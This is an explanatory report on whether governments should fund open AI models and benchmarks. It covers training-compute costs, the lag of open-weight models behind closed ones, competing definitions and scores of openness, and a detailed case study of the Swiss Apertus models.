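# Public money for open AI models and open evaluation indexes

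## What AI models and benchmarks are made of, and what they cost

An open AI model is one that its developer publishes for others to download, run on their own machines and change. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google release many of these models. Universities, nonprofits and public consortia release others, often with government grants or time on a public supercomputer. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and evaluation indexes, which combine several benchmarks into one score or ranking. Some campaigners want governments to spend more on open models, benchmarks and indexes. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how much a model costs to build and how good open models already are.

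### How developers build a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate an output. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. During pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the program. After each batch, the training software compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and slightly adjusts every weight to make the correct tokens more likely.

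Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If given a request for a cake recipe, it may produce a recipe, or it may produce more requests like those posted on a cooking forum. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, then has it attempt many tasks and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or software that checks whether code works.

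Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. It uses the weights without changing them, and it costs something every time.

Developers differ in how much of this they release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Lambert (2026) calls such a model "open source" in *Open Language Models*. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, is available only through its owner's service. Some models fall between these categories.

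### What one training run costs

A common rule of thumb gives the compute, or processing power, that pretraining needs: six operations, times the number of parameters, times the number of training tokens. The six comes from simple counting. For each token, a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four operations more. For a model with 9 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

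6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²³ operations

If each chip performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training takes 4.3 billion chip-seconds, or about 1.2 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour). That rate is about 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. A cluster of 1,024 chips would need about seven weeks. At an illustrative price of two dollars per GPU hour, the run would cost $2.4 million. Newer chips would need fewer hours, but each hour costs more to rent.

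The example is close to Google's Gemma 2 9B, which took 4.3 × 10²³ operations to train, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. The table compares the example with Epoch AI's estimates for four models, converted at the same assumed chip speed. The last two columns show scale only, since the developers used other chips and, for the biggest models, far more of them.

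| Model | Operations | GPU hours at the assumed speed | Time on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B (2022, open-weight) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.8 million | 5 weeks |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024, open-weight) | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1 million | 5½ weeks |
| Worked example | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.2 million | 7 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026, open-weight) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 22 million | 2.4 years |
| GPT-5 (2025, closed; speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 147 million | 16 years |

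Training a small model costs a few million dollars in chip time, and training one near the frontier costs tens or hundreds of times as much.

BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, has almost twenty times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B but took slightly less compute to train. Given BLOOM's size and compute, the rule of thumb implies about two training tokens per parameter, compared with more than 1,100 in the worked example. Across models, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and recent models are trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than is optimal under those laws. Developers accept this inefficiency because smaller models cost less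 to run once trained.

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for these models the rule counts only the active weights. The biggest model in K2-Horizon, a family of six fully open models from the United Arab Emirates, has 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time. Four of the six models share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens (Xing 2026, *K2-Horizon*). If the biggest model went through all of it once, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, between five and six times as many as in the worked example.

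All these figures cover one successful run. Before that run, a developer tests settings on smaller models, and large runs crash or go wrong and have to restart from an earlier point. The figures leave out those hours, as well as salaries. In *Position*, a conference paper that calls for public funding of AI, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining takes engineers who can handle supercomputers, and that even downloading and storing a large dataset is hard for volunteers on ordinary hardware.

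Producing training data can also take compute. About 10 trillion of the tokens that Xing's team prepared for pretraining are synthetic, meaning software generated them. A model uses roughly two operations per active parameter to generate each token. If a 9-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens, that would add 1.8 × 10²³ operations, a third as many as the worked training run uses.

Post-training adds to the cost, and money alone may not be enough for it. Tan and colleagues argue that the most useful data records how people use a model and which answers they prefer. Each company keeps this data to itself, so the firms with the most users keep pulling ahead. That seems right for conversation, where quality is a matter of taste, but user data matters less for mathematics and code, where software can check many of the answers without users.

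Running a model takes enough memory to hold its weights. The 9-billion-parameter example takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single good graphics card. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It has the highest score in *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a comparison of open-weight models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI systems. Anyone may download Kimi, but few people own a machine that can run it, because even at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece.

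Most users therefore rent access from a hosting company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Even so, in its survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, more than named any other, while 17% said that the models were not good enough.

### What a benchmark does

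A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* comes with short descriptions of dozens of them. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. Other benchmarks test practical work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 jobs that a model must do by typing commands on a computer, and test software checks whether each job got done. FrontierCode's tasks are changes to real software projects, scored on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Open-ended office work may have no right answer to check, so GDPval-AA compares two models' results blind and turns the wins and losses into a rating, much as chess federations rate players.

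Building and maintaining a benchmark costs much less than training a model. Experts have to write and check the tasks, each new model requires another round of inference, and someone has to fix mistakes. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for instance, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but corrects the checking software. Benchmarks can also become less reliable over time. Once the questions are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers.

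### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually expressed as the number of days since a closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model.

The newest estimate of the lag is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it as of 3 December 2026 with an Artificial Analysis index that keeps scores comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag depends a good deal on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached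 the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

An average over many days is steadier. In September 2026, Mozilla cited Epoch AI's estimate of an average gap of about four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the top open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average gap rose to six months. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so this series shows no sign that the gap is closing.

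Other estimates are similar. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. At the end of November, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, reported two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

The gap is wider in some fields. In cybersecurity, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute found one of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *how far behind are open models*, an undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those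 with private ones. The difference could come from contamination or from developers tuning their models towards public tests. In either case, results on public questions probably understate how far behind open models are.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index, when the best closed model was already at 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that this score put the open model 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

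All of these numbers are for open-weight models, and nearly all the top models in that group come from companies that don't release their training data. Fully open models score lower. On the current version of its main index, Artificial Analysis gives 46 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro and 18 to K2 Horizon 375B, the strongest fully open model in the comparison.

This gap is harder to express in months because the index has changed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that K2 Horizon had 47 points on the older version in early September 2026. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored at least 51 on nearly the same version. K2 Horizon was therefore at least six months behind the best closed models when it appeared, and possibly much more, since a closed model could have passed 47 well before March. This wider gap is the relevant one for public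 funding, because a university or public consortium that publishes everything is competing in the fully open group.

### Two claims about openness and money

Campaigners for public AI argue that AI models, and the indexes that rank them, should be open, and that the public should pay for them. Tan and colleagues argue that the second claim follows from the first, at least for models, because weights are no use to most people without the compute to adapt and run them, so openness alone will not spread access. They want public money for data, post-training and inference as well as pretraining.

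But a person can accept either claim and reject the other. Moonshot AI and Amazon already release the weights of strong models for free as a business decision, so someone who cares only about having open models might see no need for public funding. A government could also pay for its citizens to use AI by buying them subscriptions to a closed model.

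## Degrees of openness and how they are scored

Developers use the word "open" for very different releases. Meta markets its Llama models as open source, although it publishes little about them except the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, uses the same term for OLMo, which comes with its training data and code. The European Open Source AI Index, a database with funding from the Dutch Research Council, compares the two to warn readers about the label. A government that wants to fund open models has to decide which kind of release to fund.

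### Three kinds of release

People use a closed model through a website or an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model. They don't have a copy, so the developer can change the model, withdraw it or raise its price.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, regardless of its licence or training data. People can run an open-weight model on hardware they control and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The licence may limit how they use the weights, and they often cannot find out what data the model was trained on.

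A fully open model comes with the data, code and documentation that another team with enough compute would need to repeat the training and check the developer's account of it. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 falls between open-weight and fully open. According to Artificial Analysis, Nvidia published more than a trillion tokens of the pretraining data and described what it held back.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

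The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, approved a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, an AI system is open source if people may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

Permission to modify software is of little use without its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A trained model has no exact equivalent of source code, so the definition requires developers to provide the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information". This is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

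The developer does not always have to provide the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows:

| Class of data | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it for as long as it stays available | Say where to get it |
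| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer has an explainable reason to withhold it, such as patients' privacy | Describe it in detail |

The definition is a little looser than this guidance because it requires a list of all publicly available data and where to find it, but not a copy of the data.

Volunteers tested the definition on about a dozen models. OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences or legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

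These results are not certificates. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argued that a working standard needs a process for checking individual systems as well as licences. The Open Source Initiative will review only legal documents, as it does for software, so a developer can announce that its model meets the definition without any official body having checked.

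### Does the definition demand enough data?

RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, recalled that data was the sticking point in negotiations over the definition. The argument has continued. The Free Software Foundation, an older campaign group, holds that a machine learning application is free only if all its training data and the related scripts respect the same four freedoms, according to the news site FOSS Force. In slides archived by FOSDEM, a conference for open source developers, the foundation adds that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch.

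In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a developer at Debian, asked the project to adopt a similar rule. Debian is a free operating system built by volunteers, and its main archive accepts only software that meets Debian's guidelines on freedom. The proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have excluded from the archive any model without its original training data, whatever its licence. Eight other people backed it, but Zhou later withdrew it.

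The critics compare models with software. Source code lets people rebuild a program and see everything that went into it, but doing the same for a model requires the training data as well as the code. Without the data, users cannot tell whether the developer had the right to use it or whether it contained the answers to a benchmark. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, a critic named Zaitsev also objects to the category of obtainable data, saying that data not freely available to everyone "is not the same as 'open source'".

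Defenders reply that people who modify models seldom return to the original data. A message to a Debian mailing list, *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), gives the example of a spam filter whose owner keeps adjusting its learned weights but has not kept all the emails that trained it. The volunteers who helped write the Open Source Initiative's definition similarly rated the code for training and data processing as more important than the data for modifying a system.

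The other defence is that developers may have no legal right to publish the data they train on. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records but not to publish them, and EU copyright law allows training on copyrighted text without giving any right to pass it on, as the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains. Even a work's public domain status can differ from country to country. If developers of open source AI had to publish all their training data, they could use only open data, and the Initiative expects that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

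The spam filter is a fair example of most modifications. Someone who wants a model to write better Welsh or follow a company's style can start from the weights. But removing something from a model is harder than adding it. If a training set turns out to contain private letters, the reliable remedy is to retrain the model without them, which requires the data. The example also doesn't address the freedom to study a system, and the Initiative itself says training data is important for that.

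The legal defence for withholding training data is strong for medical models and weaker for general-purpose ones. Artificial Analysis gives full marks for data access to the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and to Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, so a developer can build a usable chatbot and still release its training data. Such models score well below the best open-weight ones on capability, and the requirement to share data may be part of the reason.

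Some critics reject the whole exercise. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, told FOSS Force (2025) that a valid definition of open source already existed. Bruce Perens, who wrote that definition, still rejects the new one.

### What well-known open releases leave out

In August 2026 Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. The dispute over whether releases must publish their data or only describe it therefore does not affect these sixteen, because they do not meet even the weaker requirement of describing it.

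Licences are less of an obstacle. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the Initiative approves. These models may still fail the definition. An approved licence covers what people may do with the files they receive, but developers might withhold files that the definition requires.

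Mozilla could mislead readers by printing the Initiative's ten-point definition of open source software beneath the finding. The ten points include free redistribution and a ban on discriminating against fields of endeavour, but they do not cover training data. Only the AI definition requires information about data. The finding also does not apply to every open model. OLMo passed the Initiative's trial, and the introduction to Mozilla's report praises a Swiss consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model.

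### A threshold or a scale

Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director in 2025, treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or misses. Mark Surman of Mozilla prefers a gradient. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), he describes a framework for assessing data, code, weights, documentation and other parts separately, without recommending a single correct level of openness.

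The EU's AI Act exempts open source AI from some duties, so it needs a yes-or-no test of openness that lawyers can apply. A graded score is more useful to a researcher choosing between two models that both fail the test, because it shows how far each falls short and in which parts.

### How the Openness Index works

The most detailed scale with a single final number is the Openness Index, which Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in December 2025. It has six components, each worth 0 to 3 points. Artificial Analysis adds the points, divides by the maximum of 18 and multiplies by 100. For each of the two data components, it scores pretraining and post-training data separately, then takes the average.

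The table shows how two models are scored. Apertus 70B is one of the most open on the list, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano is a closed model with the lowest score.

| Component | What earns 3 points | Apertus 70B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Anyone can download them | 3 | 1 |
| Licence for weights | Commercial use, no credit required, no meaningful limits | 3 | 0 |
| Access to training data | The developer shares all of it | 3 | 0 |
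| Licence for training data | Same as for the weights | 1 | 0 |
| Disclosure of methods | All key technical details | 3 | 0 |
| Training code | Complete code or a guide, with commercial use allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | | 16 | 1 |
| Score out of 100 | | 89 | 6 |

Apertus gets 6 points for availability, 4 for data and 6 for methodology, a total of 16 out of 18, or 0.89. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) records that its weights have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Apertus*, an announcement on the Open Source Initiative's forum, lists the training code, documentation and intermediate versions of the weights among the published materials. Apertus loses two points for the data licence because some of the data requires users to credit its source.

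GPT-5 nano gets its only point because customers can use it through an API. It would get 2 points if the API showed all the text the model generates, including its reasoning. OpenAI does not release the weights and discloses too little about data, methods or code for the model to get any other points, so it scores 1 out of 18, or 6 out of 100 after rounding.

No model had full marks at launch, and the top score on the current leaderboard is still 89. The first fourteen entries all score 89, with identical marks on data and availability. The Artificial Analysis specification lists no model that earns more than 1 point for its data licence, so in practice the scale stops at 89 and cannot distinguish between the most open models.

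### Which choices drive the score

Licences count as much as access. A model that anyone can download but only researchers may use, such as the first Llama, gets 3 points for access and none for its licence. A closed model with a fully visible API gets 2 points for access and none for its licence, one point less in total, although a university could run only the downloadable model on its own machines. Kimi K2 loses 2 points, or 11 on the final scale, because its licence requires users to credit the developer.

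Two-thirds of the points are for transparency. A model with downloadable weights and an unrestricted licence, but no information about how the developer made it, gets 6 of 18 points, a score of 33. A closed model with a fully visible API gets 12 points if its developer has published all the training data, with credit required, along with the methods and code. Those 12 points consist of 2 for availability, 4 for data and 6 for methodology, and give a score of 67, the same as Nemotron Nano 9B v2. This order makes sense for a laboratory that wants to repeat the training, but it should be reversed for a hospital that wants to run a model without sending patient records to another company.

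If availability and transparency each counted for half of the score, the weights-only model would rise from 33 to 50 and Apertus from 89 to 92. The gap between them would shrink from 56 points to 42.

A developer that withholds its data loses points for both the data and the licence, since unreleased data has no licence to score. Sharing all the data under a licence that requires attribution earns 4 points, while only describing it in detail earns 1.

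Artificial Analysis publishes the component scores next to the total and does not assume that any particular score is best. The components are more useful than the total to someone with a specific purpose. The European Open Source AI Index uses other criteria, including a model card (a short standard description of a model), a peer-reviewed paper and documentation of the hardware. It lists YuLan-Mini, a Chinese university model, ahead of Apertus.

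Assessing one component in detail can also change how open a model appears, since a developer can share its data and still document it rather poorly. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* examines the public summary of the training data for a newer version of the Swiss model and gives the summary 54% for transparency, a grade C. The summary mentions web crawlers, for instance, without explaining how the developers used them.

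### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Openness Index covers what a developer releases with a particular model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on how much they disclose, so a company can score well without letting anyone download a model. Its 100 indicators cover the model and its training data, as well as matters such as how people use the product and how the company measures its effects.

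The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, and their average score is 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release the weights of strong models.

The five companies that release weights scored higher on average in every area than the eight that do not. But releasing weights is poor evidence that a company will explain where its data came from. IBM, which releases its Granite models, contributes 19 points to the group's average by itself, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all in the bottom half of the table.

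The average fell by 17 points from the year before, but companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, because the researchers also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. For six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers collected the information themselves with help from an AI agent, and they may have missed disclosures that the companies would have pointed out.

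All 13 are companies, so the index cannot show whether publicly funded developers disclose more than commercial ones.

### Three hard cases

Many downloadable models, including Llama, Gemma and many DeepSeek models, have licences that ban certain uses, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). These models are open-weight but don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because people may not use them for every purpose. The Free Software Foundation's licensing manager objects even to well-intentioned bans and calls the "Responsible AI" family of licences unethical as well as nonfree, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

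Public bodies may want licences that ban unethical use. PEReN, a French government centre that advises regulators on digital technology, prefers very open models with such licences. A ministry that wrote this preference into a grant would be funding models that the Open Source Initiative does not count as open source.

On the Openness Index, a model loses one point for the same ban, so Apertus would drop from 89 to 83 if its licence ruled out some uses. The index would deduct two points if the licence required users to credit the developer. The Initiative's definition treats the ban as the more serious restriction, because it breaks the first freedom, while a duty to give credit need not break any.

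A harder case is a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient records, then publishes the weights, the code and a thorough description of the records. The model can meet the Initiative's definition, because another hospital could assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. But it is not fully open, because nobody else can repeat the original training. On the Openness Index it would get 6 points for availability, 1 for data and 6 for methodology, which converts to 72 out of 100.

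The Free Software Foundation would call the hospital's model nonfree. But it accepts that using some nonfree applications can be just, as long as their software is free and people can retrain them or train them further, FOSS Force reported in February 2025. For a model like this one, the foundation and the Initiative disagree more about what to call it than about what the hospital should hand over.

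Finally, a team may fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained. Suppose the original developer released the weights under an unrestricted licence but disclosed nothing about the data, and the team publishes all of its own data and code. The new model still fails the Initiative's definition, which covers the data information and code behind the weights, including the original developer's. Gaps in the original release also limit the new model's score from Artificial Analysis. The model would get full marks for access to the post-training data and none for the pretraining data, an average of 1.5 out of 3. If the team's data licence required credit, the model would average 0.5 for data licensing, bringing its total to 8 points before any for methods and code.

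The team cannot close this gap by releasing more, because it never had the missing data. A public body that wants a fully open model has to build on an existing one, such as Olmo or Apertus, or pay to pretrain a new one.

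## How open state-backed and commercial developers are

Three developers made the fourteen models that share the top score, 89 out of 100, on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index. Eight come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), four from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and two from the Swiss AI Initiative. The models at the bottom come from OpenAI and xAI. Public funding does not fully explain the ranking, because Ai2 is a nonprofit built on philanthropy and the next model on the list, with 83 points, comes from the chip company Nvidia.

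### What each developer releases

A state-backed developer depends mainly on public money or public computers. A commercial developer trains models to make money from them, directly or through other products. Ai2 fits neither description well, since donors and partners fund much of its work and public grants fund some of it.

| Developer and model | Type | What others get | What the developer keeps back |
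|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Olmo | Nonprofit | Weights, training data, code, methods | Very little |
| Institute of Foundation Models, K2 | State-backed | Weights, training data, code, methods | Very little |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | State-backed | Weights, training data, code, methods | Criteria for some safety tests |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Commercial | Weights, code, methods, much of the data | The rest of the data |
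| DeepSeek, R1 | Commercial | Weights | Datasets and training software |
| Meta, Llama | Commercial | Weights, under a restrictive licence | Training data |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Commercial | Use through OpenAI's service | Weights, data and code |

Ai2 also publishes the tools it uses to make Olmo, including software for preparing training text, pretraining, post-training and running benchmarks. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a study of 14 open model projects, lists 265 datasets from Ai2, more than from any other project it covers.

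The K2 models get full marks for access to their pretraining and post-training data. Their developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, belongs to a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded. Other developers also train on the institute's datasets. For example, the training data for both versions of Apertus includes text from MegaMath, the institute's mathematics collection.

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores one point below the leaders on an 18-point scale because of data access. Nvidia discloses the whole mix of training data and shares a substantial part of it, but not all.

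Most other companies release at most the weights. OpenAI long opposed releasing its leading models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's licence for Llama is stricter. Anyone who adapts the model must keep "Llama" in the new model's name, and companies above a certain size need a special licence.

### Who paid for Apertus

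Apertus's developers have documented nearly everything about it, including what went wrong. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, made the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter sizes.

According to the launch announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer for Apertus and for research on models for particular fields. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, provided further funding. Partners also contributed, most notably Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company.

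The main part of Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), and the team used up to 4,096 of them at once. The main training run took about 6 million GPU hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, the full 10 million hours would cost $20 million. CSCS owns the machine, so nobody was billed that amount, but other scientists could have used the time. The electricity for training cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences.

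The rule of thumb for training compute puts this in proportion:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus used about two-thirds of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Apertus therefore had far less compute than the American frontier models, but not dramatically less than a strong Chinese one. Any large gap between Apertus and the Chinese models must also have other causes, such as model design, data and post-training.

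### How the Apertus team chose its data

The first version trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. The team used only openly available data and tried to respect the wishes of website owners who did not want AI developers to use their pages.

Website owners can state in a file called robots.txt which automated crawlers may copy their site. Developers who honour these files usually check them only when they crawl, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 would still have its pages from 2015 in older collections.

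The technical report, *Apertus*, says the team ranked websites by how much text they contributed and picked the top million English sites and the top million others. The team then fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted all text from that site, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest.

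The method has gaps. The two lists left out smaller sites, and the team treated a site as usable if it found no robots.txt file, even though the owner might never have heard of the file. Still, the team went further than developers who check only when they crawl.

To protect privacy, the team used software to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. To limit copying, it trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which leaves out some tokens when adjusting the weights, about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so it is less able to reproduce the passage word for word. The team tested this by planting extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some up to 128 times, and the model still did not reproduce them verbatim.

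The team published the scripts that prepared the data, so anyone can inspect these choices. *Apertus tested*, a review by the German technology site heise online, placed Apertus in a small group of models whose developers publish everything.

### Early criticism and version 1.5

Within weeks of Apertus's launch, some users called it "unusable" and complained that it failed basic questions, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for the public broadcaster Swissinfo. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that works with Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American ones at launch.

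Defenders of Apertus replied that its critics had judged it as the wrong kind of product. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, argued in Swissinfo's *Apertus critics "misunderstand" Swiss AI model* that Apertus is a base that researchers, companies and public offices should adapt to their own tasks, and that nobody had set out to make a Swiss ChatGPT.

This defence is only a partial answer. The team released instruction-tuned versions alongside the base models, so it was reasonable to test them as assistants. People who want a base model to adapt can also choose from stronger open-weight models. The defence works best for users who need to know what data a model was trained on.

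The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The new version works with images and audio as well as text, and handles inputs four times as long as the previous version could. Users can also have it reason step by step before answering, which raised the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 51.2 to 71.4.

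*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the Apertus models with others of similar size. The smaller Apertus model beat every other model in the comparison at following precise instructions, including open-weight ones, but it scored 84.8 on questions about scanned documents, against 95.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 65.9 at finding and combining information in texts of about 128,000 tokens, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 94.9. The larger Apertus was also slightly behind Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B at calling software tools, although Olmo has less than half as many parameters. Olmo is fully open too, so publishing the data can't be the whole reason Apertus lags.

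The models remain unreliable on facts. On one set of short questions, they attempted more than eight in ten and made up answers to roughly six or seven in ten. They also sometimes name another company as their developer, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found no such statements in the post-training data they checked, and suspect that the models learned this from text generated by other AI models.

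Some problems came from how university projects run. The team had to discard its first attempt at training the smaller model, partly because the data was scattered across researchers' personal folders. The launch scripts left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code, and nobody noticed in time. The supercomputer's automatic clean-up rules later deleted part of the data, which the team had to regenerate.

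Although the developer has its own national supercomputer, it trained the larger model on half the planned number of tokens to free the chips for the next Apertus project. As a result, the model trained on fewer images and recordings, and it did little better than the small one on most image tests.

Few companies would publish a list of mistakes like this, and it may be more useful to another public team than the weights.

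Apertus 1.5 has an Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads it from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy. The developers also withhold the criteria they used when testing by hand whether the model could help someone build weapons or commit other serious crimes, because the criteria themselves could help such a person.

### Who uses Apertus

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times within a year of its release. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* put the total at more than six million by the end of October 2026. For comparison, an interviewee from Meta told Linåker's team that Llama and its derivatives had reached 650 million downloads, though Llama had been out longer.

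Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation may download a model many times and never use it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the Apertus community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. There may be others, because users of an open model do not have to report that they use it.

The best public-sector example is the Canton of Ticino, which uses an adapted version of Apertus to translate official documents in-house. The Swiss AI Initiative announced the project in March 2026 on its *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* website. The cantonal migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages and does not want to send them to a commercial service. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages.

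The Basel news site Bajour runs the model on local machines to prepare political news for its daily newsletter. Its journalists also built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts so they can compare what politicians said with what they later did.

Both jobs could in principle run on an open-weight model with undisclosed training data. Ticino needs control over its documents, which any model run on its own machines would provide. Bajour's editor Samuel Hufschmid says his newsroom knows what it is building on, a reason that applies only to fully open models.

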